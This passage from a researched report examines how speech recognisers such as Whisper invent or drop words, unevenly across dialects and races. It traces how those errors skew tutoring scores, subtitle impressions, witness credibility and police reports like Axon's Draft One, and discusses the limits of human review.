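Later tests have found that other companies' recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech recognition, tested several recognisers on recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25 per cent of the files, and FunASR for 29 per cent. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset in which people marked inventions by hand, reports rates between 21 and 44 per cent for the recognisers it covers, on its own collection of audio. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech, and it answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." The question implied that there was a speaker, which may have encouraged the invention, and a single example can't give a rate.

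Whisper itself still produces text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli played the large v3 version 42 clips of empty rooms, and it produced words for 62 per cent of them. It also did so for 97 per cent of music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same version produced text for 40 per cent of non-speech recordings.

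These percentages are far above the 1.4 per cent from the aphasia interviews because these recordings contain no speech, so any transcribed words are invented. They do not estimate how much of a police interview a recogniser would make up. The rate depends heavily on the audio. Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips in which Whisper had invented or endlessly repeated text. Such clips made up 55 per cent of one set of noisy YouTube recordings, but only 0.4 per cent of a set that its makers had cut to contain speech. Audio from a body camera left running between conversations is probably more like the noisy set.

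The problem may also spread to new models. Whisper large v3 is still by far the most popular open recogniser, with about 4.6 million downloads a month, and developers use its transcripts to train other models, usually after filtering out the invented passages. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the examples that could teach a new model to output no text during silence, because the model is never trained on a silent recording with an empty transcript.

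Adding silent recordings to the training data reduces invented text. One Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly in this way, produced text for only 17 per cent of the empty-room clips. But it had also learned to produce less text when people were speaking, and it correctly transcribed only 41 per cent of spoken test phrases, compared with 70 per cent for the original.

As a remedy, Zolkepli collected the phrases that Whisper most often invents, such as "thank you for watching", and generated recordings of a synthetic voice saying them. After training on these and the silent recordings, the best version wrote words for one of the 42 empty-room clips and correctly transcribed 83 per cent of the spoken phrases. It still invented words for 48 per cent of real recordings without a voice. Zolkepli did not compare accents or dialects, so an agency choosing a recogniser that invents fewer words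 would still need to check whether it leaves out more of some speakers' words than others'.

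## How transcription errors change later scores and judgments

When a speech recogniser leaves out some of a speaker's words, it often does no harm because the rest of the answer makes the meaning clear. The omission matters when a score or decision depends on whether the speaker said one particular thing.

### When a lost statement looks like silence

The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people the police interview say something that helps them, such as where they were on the night of a burglary. Transcription sometimes loses such a statement but never invents one. It keeps 95 per cent of these statements for speakers in Group A and 75 per cent for speakers in Group B. For every 1,000 interviews with each group, the results would be:

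| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers who made a helpful statement | 300 | 300 |
| Helpful statements kept | 285 | 225 |
| Helpful statements lost | 15 | 75 |
| Transcripts without a helpful statement | 715 | 775 |
| Share of those transcripts that hide one | 2.1% | 9.7% |

If p is the share of speakers who make a helpful statement, and r is the share of those statements that transcription keeps, the last row is

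p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

A detective who finds no helpful statement in a transcript will probably assume that the speaker didn't make one. That assumption is wrong for about one in 48 such transcripts from Group A and about one in ten from Group B. So a detective who treats all transcripts the same way is wrong more than four times as often about Group B, and has no way of noticing.

Telling the detective how much transcription loses would help only a little. The detective could read less into the absence of a helpful statement in a Group B transcript, but identifying which 75 of the 775 transcripts had lost one would require the recordings. The problem also grows when helpful statements are more common. If 60 per cent of speakers made one, the shares in the last row would rise to 7 per cent and 27 per cent.

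Lost words can also help a speaker. If transcription drops admissions, the group with the worse transcripts will look more innocent than it is. But job applicants, patients and people bringing an appeal mostly speak to make a case for themselves or to get help, so lost words probably hurt them more often than they help.

Comparing the groups' totals might not reveal the problem either. In the example, a helpful statement appears in 28.5 per cent of Group A's transcripts and 22.5 per cent of Group B's, which might make someone suspicious. But if 38 per cent of Group B had made such a statement, both groups' transcripts would show the same rate, 28.5 per cent, and a bias check that compared those rates would miss the problem.

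### Tutors whose lead disappeared

Something very similar happened to a group of American maths tutors. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, studied a nonprofit whose tutors teach small groups of ninth-grade students over video. Whisper transcribes the sessions, and a language model called RoBERTa then labels each thing the tutor says as one of six "talk moves" (ways of speaking that help students learn) or as none of them. For example, asking "Can you give an example of an ordered pair?" counts as pressing for accuracy. The tutor's coach sees how often the tutor used each move.

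Experts who labelled human transcripts of the sessions found talk moves in 27.1 per cent of Black tutors' utterances and 23.3 per cent of white tutors'. When the software scored Whisper's transcripts of the same utterances, it found them in 20.2 per cent and 19.8 per cent. The shortfall was 6.9 percentage points for Black tutors and 3.5 for white tutors, which reduced the Black tutors' lead from 3.8 points to 0.4. Most of the lead remained when the same software scored human transcripts, so the loss came mainly from Whisper.

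Ezema and colleagues consider a system biased if it gives different scores to people whose human-verified scores are the same. This test is stricter than comparing the two averages, which would have made these scores look fair. Under the stricter definition, nearly equal averages can be evidence of bias, because the two groups had not performed equally.

Noise does not easily explain the result. The researchers matched Black and white tutors' utterances on length and on the tutor's pronouns and graduation year (a stand-in for age), much as Koenecke and colleagues had done. They also matched on signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the voice stands out from the background. In the 12,572 matched utterances, Whisper's word error rate (WER) was 48 per cent for Black tutors and 39 per cent for white tutors. Whisper's repeated phrases can inflate WER, so the researchers relied mainly on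 a related measure that cannot exceed 100 per cent, which gave rates of 31 and 24 per cent.

Whisper dropped and substituted more of the Black tutors' words than the white tutors'. The gap remained for short phrases that tutors of both races had said, even after the researchers cut each phrase out of its recording so that Whisper could not use the surrounding words. In those phrases, Whisper dropped 21 per cent of Black men's words and 15 per cent of white men's, but about the same share for Black and white women. Dropped words could easily hide a talk move, such as a request for reasoning. Without "why", "Why is the slope increasing?" becomes a yes-or-no question.

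The researchers then trained Whisper further on about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and the same number from white tutors. The table gives results before and after this training for the utterances that the experts had labelled. F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that falls both when the software misses a talk move and when it reports one that isn't there.

| | White tutors | Black tutors |
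|---|---|---|
| WER, original Whisper | 32% | 44% |
| WER, retrained Whisper | 28% | 35% |
| F1 of scores from human transcripts | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| F1 of scores from original Whisper | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| F1 of scores from retrained Whisper | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Retraining cut the WER gap from 12 points to 7. It also restored nearly half the scoring accuracy that Black tutors had lost, but none of what white tutors had lost. By F1, which gives rare talk moves as much weight as common ones, the scores were now more accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors. But when the researchers counted every utterance equally, the odds of a scoring mistake were still 39 per cent higher for Black tutors, down from 50 per cent, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

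Ezema and colleagues report how accurate the scores became but not how many talk moves the software found after retraining, so it is unclear whether the Black tutors' lead returned. The extra training speech came from the same tutoring programme. If it included the same tutors, Whisper may have improved partly by adapting to their voices, and the improvement would be smaller for new tutors.

The researchers also tried leaving Whisper unchanged and training the scoring software on both human and machine transcripts, to make it handle errors better. This raised F1 by only 0.01 for Black tutors and lowered it by 0.03 for white tutors, so the gap closed mostly because the software did worse for white tutors. The software probably can't learn to detect questions that are missing from the transcript.

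### How much the tutoring result proves

The study covers 34 tutors, and the expert labels cover only 26 of them, 13 Black and 13 white. The difference between the two groups in the expert labels could have arisen by chance (p = 0.091), so the study does not establish that Black tutors at this nonprofit taught better.

That weakness matters less for the effect of transcription, because the experts and the software judged the same utterances. Even if the Black tutors in the sample happened to be unusually good, the software's scores failed to reflect it. But the researchers did not directly test whether the drop in scores was larger for Black tutors than chance would produce. They found that Black tutors had a significant lead with human transcripts but not with Whisper's. This is weaker evidence, because a small change in a lead can move it across the significance threshold. It may be more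 accurate to say that the lead shrank than that it vanished, since the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for repeated recordings of the same tutor, still estimated 31 per cent higher odds of a talk move for Black tutors in Whisper's transcripts, down from 56 per cent in human ones.

The experts also worked from human transcripts rather than the audio. If the human transcribers lost some of the Black tutors' words too, even the 27.1 per cent figure is too low.

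These scores have little effect on anyone's career because the nonprofit shows them only to coaches, who use them to help tutors improve. Ezema and colleagues want the coaches to know that the scores are less accurate for Black tutors. An employer that used the same software to decide whose contract to renew would be relying on scores that miss more of the Black tutors' good teaching than of the white tutors'.

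### Job interviews

In the best evidence from hiring, however, biased transcription caused no meaningful bias in interview scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed every interview by hand and with four speech recognisers, then trained software to score the answers from each kind of transcript. The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly all the comparisons by race, gender and whether English was the person's second language. The scores still tracked the observed ratings about as closely in each group, and the software did not meaningfully widen or narrow the differences between groups.

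This study is much larger than the one on tutors, and it gives reason to doubt that a gap in WER always becomes a gap in scores. The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. The tutoring software judged each utterance without seeing what came before or after. A tutor may press for reasoning with a single word, and if Whisper drops it, the software has no other evidence to use. Interview answers are longer, and an applicant who describes organising a project will probably show the same skill in several sentences, so the software can miss some of them and still reach the same score.

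Hickman and colleagues also trained their scoring software on each kind of transcript, so it could learn which words are transcribed reliably. An employer who buys a recogniser from one company and scoring software from another may not get that benefit. The result also doesn't cover every way of scoring an interview. Software that only counts how many of the desired points an applicant mentions is more like the tutoring software.

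*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate speech recognisers by the harm their errors do in a particular setting. The contrast between tutoring and job interviews supports this.

### People who read faulty subtitles

Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, found that human readers often don't make allowances for a machine's mistakes. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The 207 American participants each watched two one-minute clips of Indian entrepreneurs giving talks, one with accurate subtitles and the other with faulty ones. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, whose WER on the chosen clips ranged from 21 to 39 per cent. For example, it transcribed "So I left my corporate job" as "So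 I met my pocket job".

The researchers used AI to give each speaker either an Indian or an American accent, while the face, gestures and words stayed the same. Participants rated the speaker and the content from 1 to 5:

| | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
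| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Faulty subtitles made speakers seem less clear and less knowledgeable, even though participants could hear what the speakers were saying. Kadoma's dissertation, *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2026), describes the experiment in more detail and reports that the faulty subtitles also made the message seem slightly less genuine.

The penalty for faulty subtitles was about the same for both accents. But both accents had identical subtitles, so the experiment tested only whether viewers penalize the same errors more harshly when the speaker has an Indian accent. Outside the laboratory, some speakers get faulty subtitles more often. Suppose faulty subtitles lower any speaker's score by half a point, and appear on 10 per cent of one group's talks and 40 per cent of another's. The first group then loses an average of 0.05 points per talk and the second loses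 0.20, even though viewers treat both groups the same.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether accent adds a further penalty. When other participants rated the accents from 0 to 100, with 100 the most American, the "American" voices averaged only 27 and the Indian ones 18. Seven speech recognisers made about as many errors on one accent as on the other. Because the accents were so similar, viewers had little reason to treat the speakers differently. The margin of error also allows an extra penalty of about a quarter of a point for either accent, half the size of the main effect.

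### Who gets the blame

An earlier and larger experiment found no effect of caption errors on ratings of the speaker. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Same Performance Really the Same?*, had five native and five non-native English speakers read the same script about the brain. They added captions with a WER of 5, 15 or 30 per cent and played each of the 420 participants one version. More errors made participants think worse of the captioning software, but not of the speaker's expertise, reliability or delivery.

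The design may explain why. Nobody in this experiment had perfect captions, and the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't noticed an error, so they were comparing people who had noticed some mistakes with people who had noticed more. Kadoma and colleagues, by contrast, showed each participant both faulty and accurate subtitles. A few visible errors may harm a speaker's reputation almost as much as many do. If so, cutting a group's WER from 30 per cent to 15 might improve its reputation less than expected. Kim and colleagues also told participants that AI had produced the captions, which may have made them more forgiving towards the speaker.

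On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed non-native speakers for the caption errors at an average of 4.9 and native speakers at 3.3. They blamed the software less when the speaker was non-native, at 3.9 compared with 5.1. The captions were identical, so the extra blame on non-native speakers was undeserved. This suggests that people whose speech is transcribed least accurately may also take more of the blame for each error.

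Unfamiliarity with the accent may explain some of that difference, however. The researchers gave native speakers' recordings only to people who knew the accent well, and non-native speakers' recordings only to people who didn't. A result in Kadoma's dissertation also hints at the opposite pattern, since speakers with the American accent were rated lower than those with the Indian one when viewers thought the subtitles were poor. Kadoma treats this as exploratory, because the experiment controlled the errors in the subtitles but not what viewers thought of them. It is still unclear whether accent changes the penalty for an error.

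### Credibility and guilt

Participants in both experiments could hear the speaker, which an appeal judge usually can't. To test the effect in courts, researchers could give some people an accurate transcript and others a faulty one, with no audio, and ask whether they believe the witness or think the defendant guilty. The faulty transcripts would contain errors that speech recognisers or court reporters actually make with different dialects. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have tested how hiring managers judge applicants from faulty transcripts alone.

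The closest evidence comes from a small student project, Hartman's *Judgments on Witness Reliability from Written Transcripts*. Hartman wrote several versions of four witness accounts of a car accident and showed them to 63 people, nearly all recruited through Facebook. Some versions contained four to six typing errors, such as "somrone". Readers rated these witnesses as less trustworthy than those whose accounts were in standard English (2.63 compared with 2.29, on a scale where 1 was best). Speakers can't make typing errors, so the readers were marking the witnesses down for the typist's mistakes. But the difference was small, most of the readers were 25 or younger, and typing errors are easier to recognise as errors than a wrong word that fits the sentence.

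Hartman also tested accounts with dialect grammar, such as "the SUV done a lot of damage". Readers trusted these witnesses almost as much as those who used standard English (2.32 against 2.29), but thought them less intelligent (2.85 against 2.51). So even a perfectly accurate transcript can put a dialect speaker at a disadvantage. This makes it harder to persuade court reporters to stop tidying dialect, since some may believe they are helping the witness.

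Even an accurate transcript in standard English may be less convincing than a voice. *For the Record* compared people who read a police interview with people who heard it, and found that the readers were more likely to think the interviewee's account untrue and to see the interviewee as defensive, aggressive and uncooperative. The University of York's *Lost in transcription* reports that people paid far more attention to pauses when a transcript marked them than when they heard them. Some readers held the pauses against the interviewee and others counted them in the interviewee's favour. Neither study compared accurate words with inaccurate ones, but both suggest that a transcriber's small choices can affect whether people believe a speaker.

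Evidence on guilt comes mainly from unclear covert police recordings. Fraser (2017), in *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there*, reports that an inaccurate police transcript can lead listeners to "hear" the wrong phrase and use it in judging the speaker's guilt. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) ran an earlier experiment with a disputed phrase from a real case, reported in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, and concluded that a warning from the judge was unlikely to undo this effect. Participants' views of guilt may also have depended on how trustworthy the defendant's style of speech made him seem. These experiments show that a wrong transcript can turn people against a defendant even when they can hear the recording. They did not compare dialects, so they can't show whether this happens more to defendants from some groups.

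### Oxygen readings and delayed treatment

No study has followed unequal transcription error through to a real verdict, hiring decision or medical treatment. Medical researchers have followed unequal measurement error that far with pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and shine light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment affects how much light gets through, and the devices tend to overstate oxygen in patients with darker skin.

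Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, which are much more accurate. Doctors would usually find a reading between 92 and 96 per cent reassuring. But the blood test showed a dangerously low oxygen level, under 88 per cent, for 11.7 per cent of those readings in Black patients and 3.6 per cent in white patients. As with the lost statement, a doctor who treats the same reassuring reading the same way for every patient is wrong about three times as often for Black patients.

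Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) then examined how this affected people in hospital with COVID-19, who qualified for certain treatments once their oxygen fell to 94 per cent. They used a statistical model to find patients whose true level had probably reached that threshold while the oximeter still showed a higher number. Nearly a quarter of these patients never had an oximeter reading low enough to qualify. Among the rest, Black patients got a qualifying reading a median of one hour later than white patients.

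That hour is a delay in recognising that a patient qualified, and a doctor might still have acted sooner because the patient was visibly struggling to breathe. But a larger 2023 study by Fawzy and colleagues found that patients whose need for treatment the oximeter had missed received it later and were more likely to return to hospital after going home. The oximeter was more likely to miss this need in Black patients than in white patients.

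The comparison shows that unequal measurement error can delay treatment even when trained professionals are watching the patient. It can't show how large the effect of transcription error would be. A small error in an oxygen reading can directly change a treatment decision by moving the reading across a threshold, whereas a judge or employer weighs a transcript alongside other evidence. The medical researchers could measure the harm because hospitals had kept blood results and treatment times. To do the same for transcripts, researchers would need the original speech, the text the decision-maker read and the decision.

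## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A wrong word in a transcript does no harm if a reviewer corrects it before anyone relies on the text. Axon's defence of Draft One depends on officers doing this, and clinics that use note-drafting software depend on doctors to do the same. But "review" can mean several tasks, and some of them can't reveal the errors that matter most.

Suppose a witness says "I was not at the house" and the draft has "I was at the house". Someone who reads only the draft has no reason to question such a fluent, plausible sentence. They can catch nonsense such as "He's bindling me", and perhaps a statement that conflicts with another part of the transcript. An officer who was at the interview can compare the draft with their memory of it, and will probably notice the missing "not" if the alibi mattered at the time. The officer is less likely to remember whether the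 witness said "this" or "that". Someone who checks the draft against the recording could catch any audible error, including words missing from the draft, as long as seeing the draft doesn't change what they hear.

### Dictated medical notes

The best evidence for review comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They followed 217 notes that 144 doctors in Massachusetts and Colorado had dictated in 2016. A speech recogniser wrote the first draft, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared each version with their own transcript of the dictation:

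| | Recogniser's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per hundred words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 64% | 15% | 8% |

An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, for example when "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" became "The patient did agree with this recommendation". The transcriptionists removed about 94 per cent of all errors and 91 per cent of the significant ones, so people can correct machine transcripts well.

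But few police forces or courts could match these conditions. The reviewers were professional transcriptionists who were trained to find errors and had the recording. Each recording had one known speaker, who talked for about six minutes on average and wanted a typist to understand. In a police interview, two or more people interrupt each other, and the officer who checks the draft has other work to do. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare doctors by accent or dialect, so the study can't show whether the transcriptionists corrected every doctor's notes equally well.

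Some errors survived both checks. One doctor dictated a prescription for the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "PRN", which means "as needed". The recogniser dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note prescribed a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain. *For the Record*, a review of clinical voice software unrelated to the police interview study of the same name, explains that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

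Even people looking for errors as part of the research missed some. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about 22 per cent of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to everyday words, but the totals in the table are probably somewhat too low.

### Reading without the recording

Doctors who send patients AI-drafted replies also have to judge fluent text they didn't write. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area handled 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply that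 still contained an error.

That result alone leaves the share of missed errors very uncertain. Twenty doctors had four errors each to catch, which made 80 chances in all. Overall, the doctors missed 24 per cent if 19 of them missed one error each, and 95 per cent if those 19 missed all four. If every doctor had the same chance of catching each error, a chance of about 47 per cent would lead one doctor in twenty to catch all four, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05.

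The doctors were checking medical advice rather than a transcript, and they may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for the reply. But they could use their medical knowledge to recognise bad advice, while someone reading a transcript with "we" in place of "he" has no comparable knowledge to help them notice the error.

Doctors did better with a more conspicuous error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted this false detail, and the least experienced left it in. One error is not enough to estimate a rate, but a treatment that never happened is probably much easier to notice than a wrong pronoun.

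### Checking a draft from memory

In the study of dictated notes, doctors typically signed the notes about a day after dictating them and probably checked the text mainly against memory. The errors left by the transcriptionists fell from 461 to 328 at this stage, so about seven in ten remained. Clinically significant errors fell by half, which suggests that the doctors paid more attention to clinically important content.

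These doctors were checking their own words, which should be easier than checking a suspect's, as an officer does. But some of them can hardly have read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they usually type question marks around a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

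Speakers don't always correct mistakes about their own words either. *Can You Trust What You Hear?* (Neil, Higham and Fox, 2020) describes an analysis of 68 investigative interviews with children, in which the interviewers misheard and altered the children's words 140 times. When the children had the chance to correct these distortions, they did so only a third of the time. Adults would probably object more often, though a witness reading a statement on a screen in court may also hesitate to contradict an official.

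The officer's memory may also change to fit the draft, as Stanley feared. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Neil and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people watched a film of a car accident and then answered a question that mentioned a barn that was not in the film. They were later more likely than other viewers to report having seen a barn. False details affect people more when they remember the event poorly and when the details are peripheral. An officer's memory is therefore probably a better check on the main facts of an interview than on a bystander's exact words.

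### Listening again with the draft in view

A written suggestion can change what people hear, so replaying the recording may not reveal a transcript's errors. The best-known demonstration uses an emergency call from 1994, in which a New Zealander, David Bain, reported finding his parents and siblings dead. A jury convicted him of murdering them. While digitising the call for a retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this interpretation, and the courts kept those seconds from the retrial jury, which acquitted Bain.

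Fraser and colleagues played the call to 190 people and gradually told them more about the case. Almost nobody heard the phrase before it was suggested to them. When the researchers suggested it to one randomly chosen group, about 30 per cent of that group heard it. About half of those people still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had agreed it was wrong. The other group learned of the phrase and the experts' rejection of it at the same time, and 14 per cent of them heard it anyway.

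In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) repeated the test with 50 students, who could replay the extract as often as they liked. None heard "I shot the prick" at first. When told that some people heard it, about half agreed that the caller might have said it. In the group given this suggestion first, nearly all who agreed were at least somewhat confident, yet all but one changed their minds when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe" instead.

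People agree more readily that a speaker "might have said" a phrase than that the speaker "said" it, so one half probably overstates the share of students who firmly heard the phrase. The recording is also an extreme case, since those four seconds may contain no words. Suggestion has much less influence on what people hear when speech is clear. But the students' quick reversals show that a reviewer's confidence in having heard a line is weak evidence that the speaker said it.

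Neil and colleagues found a similar effect with real words. They filmed two mock police interviews and added static that made the speech difficult, but not impossible, to understand. Each of the 84 participants watched both videos with no subtitles, accurate subtitles, or subtitles in which five phrases had become incriminating. For example, "grab him" became "stab him". Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had seen subtitles to rely only on the audio, and asked all the participants what the suspects had said:

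| | No subtitles | Accurate subtitles | Incriminating subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the word the suspect spoke | 11% | 59% | 10% |
| Recalled the false, incriminating word | 4% | 6% | 54% |
| Reported a mismatch between text and audio | not asked | 20% | 27% |

People with false subtitles reported hardly more mismatches than people whose subtitles were accurate, and about half noticed none. Those with false subtitles also rated the interviews as more incriminating than people without subtitles did, at 3.3 compared with 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second experiment, a warning before the video reduced the effect for some participants, but a warning afterwards made no difference. This gives some support to teaching officers about likely mistakes before they open a draft. But the participants were following an interview, not checking a transcript, and a reviewer who replays each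 line should do better.

People can miss important errors even when they are looking for them. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington told a House of Lords committee about a University of York experiment in which participants had to correct a speech recogniser's transcript. The recogniser had transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement, and only 40 per cent of participants corrected it. Harrington gives neither the number of participants nor the overall share of errors they missed, so this may be one of the worst cases.

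Reviewers who correct transcripts in real time also leave many errors, even when the recording is clear. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 20 groups of three, mostly computer science students, correct captions while a ten-minute video played without pausing. The speaker was a professional with clear pronunciation, and the editors shared his native language, German. The groups reduced the word error rate (WER) from 9.3 to 6.2 per cent on average, so two-thirds of the errors remained. More than half of the editors said they could not follow the content at all. An officer who corrected a live transcript during an interview might therefore understand less of what was said.

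Time pressure doesn't explain every failure. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) tested people editing AI-written descriptions of videos. Most editors working from one type of draft restored a conspicuous missing instruction in a cookery video, but only one of 13 corrected "turn the paper 45 degrees" when the video showed a 90-degree turn. This task involved sight rather than hearing, but the editors were similarly poor at noticing a plausible wrong detail.

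### Why a second listener should start without the draft

An officer who reviews a transcript usually knows what the case is about, which makes a suggested wording more persuasive. In an Australian murder trial, a detective's transcript of a covert recording quoted the defendant as whispering "at the start we made a pact". The defence objected but could offer no better version, and the judge listened to the recording before letting the jury use the transcript. The jury found the defendant guilty. Fraser later concluded that the speech sounds did not support the phrase at all. Fraser and Stevenson tested the same recording on listeners in *The power and persistence of contextual priming*. Fraser reports in *Forensic Transcription* that the suggested phrase had only a weak effect on people who knew nothing about the case, but most of those who had heard a story resembling the trial accepted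 it.

Listening again with the transcript in view is therefore not an independent check. Suppose, using hypothetical figures for illustration, that a reviewer who has seen the draft agrees with a correct line 90 per cent of the time and with a wrong line 50 per cent of the time. The reviewer's agreement raises the odds that the line is right by a factor of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A listener who hasn't seen the draft might produce the draft's wording only 60 per cent of the time when it is right, and perhaps 2 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A match from this listener raises the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.02, or 30. It is stronger evidence because the unaided listener, despite making more mistakes, is very unlikely to make the same mistake as the draft.

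The study of dictated notes has this problem too. The researchers prepared their reference transcripts with the transcriptionists' versions in front of them, so they may have repeated some of the transcriptionists' mistakes and not counted them as errors. They played the audio repeatedly and at different speeds, which probably kept such cases rare. Neil and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw someone else's faulty transcript before transcribing a recording tended to copy its errors.

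Unaided listening also has drawbacks. Harrington (2026), in *Transcription in noise*, asked 135 people without linguistic training to transcribe short clips of standard southern British English. They got 84 per cent of the words right in mild noise but only 49 per cent in heavy noise. Omissions made up 57 per cent of their errors in mild noise and 73 per cent in heavy noise. An omission may be safer than a wrong word if the listener marks the gap, but a court can't use a record that is half missing. A good transcript also helps listeners. In the experiment by Neil and colleagues, people with accurate subtitles recalled over five times as many of the key words as people with none.

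A reviewer could get both benefits by writing down an important passage before looking at the draft, then comparing the two. Forensic transcription experts work in a similar way. They usually begin with no information about the case, and more than one person normally works on the recording. Harrington's evidence to the Lords describes a recording in which the police thought the speakers were discussing weights of drugs. An expert who transcribed it independently found that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. Transcribing an indistinct recording this way can take 60 to 100 times its length, so no police force could do it for every interview.

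A reviewer who has reason to doubt a draft transcript may not need to transcribe the recording from scratch. Neil and colleagues describe an American murder case in which the prosecution's transcript of a 911 call quoted the suspect as saying "I saw blood on her forehead". The victim's body was under a sheet, so only someone who had looked beneath it could have known about the blood. Defence lawyers went back to the recording and showed that the suspect had said "headboard".

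### When the reviewer does not know the dialect

Review could make unequal error better or worse. If a recogniser makes *e* errors per hundred words and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, the number left is

e(1 − c)

Suppose a recogniser makes 20 errors per hundred words for speakers of African American English (AAE) and 10 for speakers of mainstream English. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors for both groups, 8 remain for AAE speakers and 4 for mainstream speakers. The gap has shrunk from 10 errors to 4, but AAE speakers still have twice as many. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the errors for AAE speakers and still catch 60 per cent for mainstream speakers, 12 and 4 remain, and AAE speakers now have three times as many. Review would then have improved the transcripts for both groups while increasing the relative disadvantage of AAE speakers.

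Reviewers will probably do worse with a dialect they don't know. Court reporters in Philadelphia often could not paraphrase AAE, and a reviewer who misunderstands a sentence will struggle to judge whether the draft has its meaning right. Someone who knows stressed "been" might suspect that "Ben" is a mistake in "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", while another reader would see only a name. Reviewers who don't know the dialect might also introduce errors, for example by changing a correct "He don't be in that neighborhood" to "He won't be in that neighborhood". But they might replay difficult speech more often, which would partly make up for their unfamiliarity.

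No published study appears to have measured the effect. Harrington recommends that transcribers know the dialect they are working with, but this is professional advice, not an experimental result. The Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence at the University of Melbourne lists a doctoral project by Eleanor Kettle on transcribing forensic recordings of non-mainstream varieties of English.

To test the effect, researchers could record AAE speakers and mainstream English speakers answering similar questions, with the same microphones in the same room. They would then write draft transcripts containing errors that recognisers make, with equal numbers of nonsensical phrases, fluent substitutions and omissions for each dialect. Half of the reviewers would know AAE well and half would not. The researchers should measure this knowledge with a comprehension test rather than infer it from a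 reviewer's race, since many of Philadelphia's black court reporters did not consider themselves speakers of the dialect.

Some reviewers would see only the draft, some would hear the interview a day before reading it, and some would have the draft and the recording together. A fourth group would transcribe the key passages before seeing the draft. For each group, the researchers would count the planted errors that reviewers corrected and the correct words they changed.

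The two kinds of reviewer would need to be compared on both mainstream English and AAE, because one group might simply contain better proofreaders. Suppose both groups catch 70 per cent of the errors in mainstream English, but those who know AAE catch 65 per cent of the errors in AAE and the others only 45 per cent. Knowing the dialect would then raise the share of AAE errors caught by 20 percentage points, and an agency could reduce the inequality by choosing reviewers who know AAE or training those who don't. If both groups did equally badly with AAE, knowing the dialect would make little difference, and the agency would do better to improve the recogniser or the recordings.

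## What police, courts and clinics keep of the original speech

A reviewer can check a transcript against the recording only if someone kept the recording. Police departments normally have body camera footage but may not have the draft that software generated from it. American appeals courts work from a certified transcript, whether or not a recording exists. A clinic that uses note-taking software may have only the finished note.

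### How Draft One turns sound into a police report

Draft One starts with the audio from an officer's body camera. The camera uploads the audio over the mobile network, software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. Axon says the draft is available within five minutes of the end of an incident. The software doesn't use the video, so if a witness points at a car and says "that one", the draft won't show which car the witness meant unless the officer adds it.

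According to Axon's product page, Draft One uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. That model accepts text and images but not sound, so a separate speech recogniser presumably produces the transcript. The page doesn't name one, which makes it hard for a police department to look up how well the recogniser handles local dialects.

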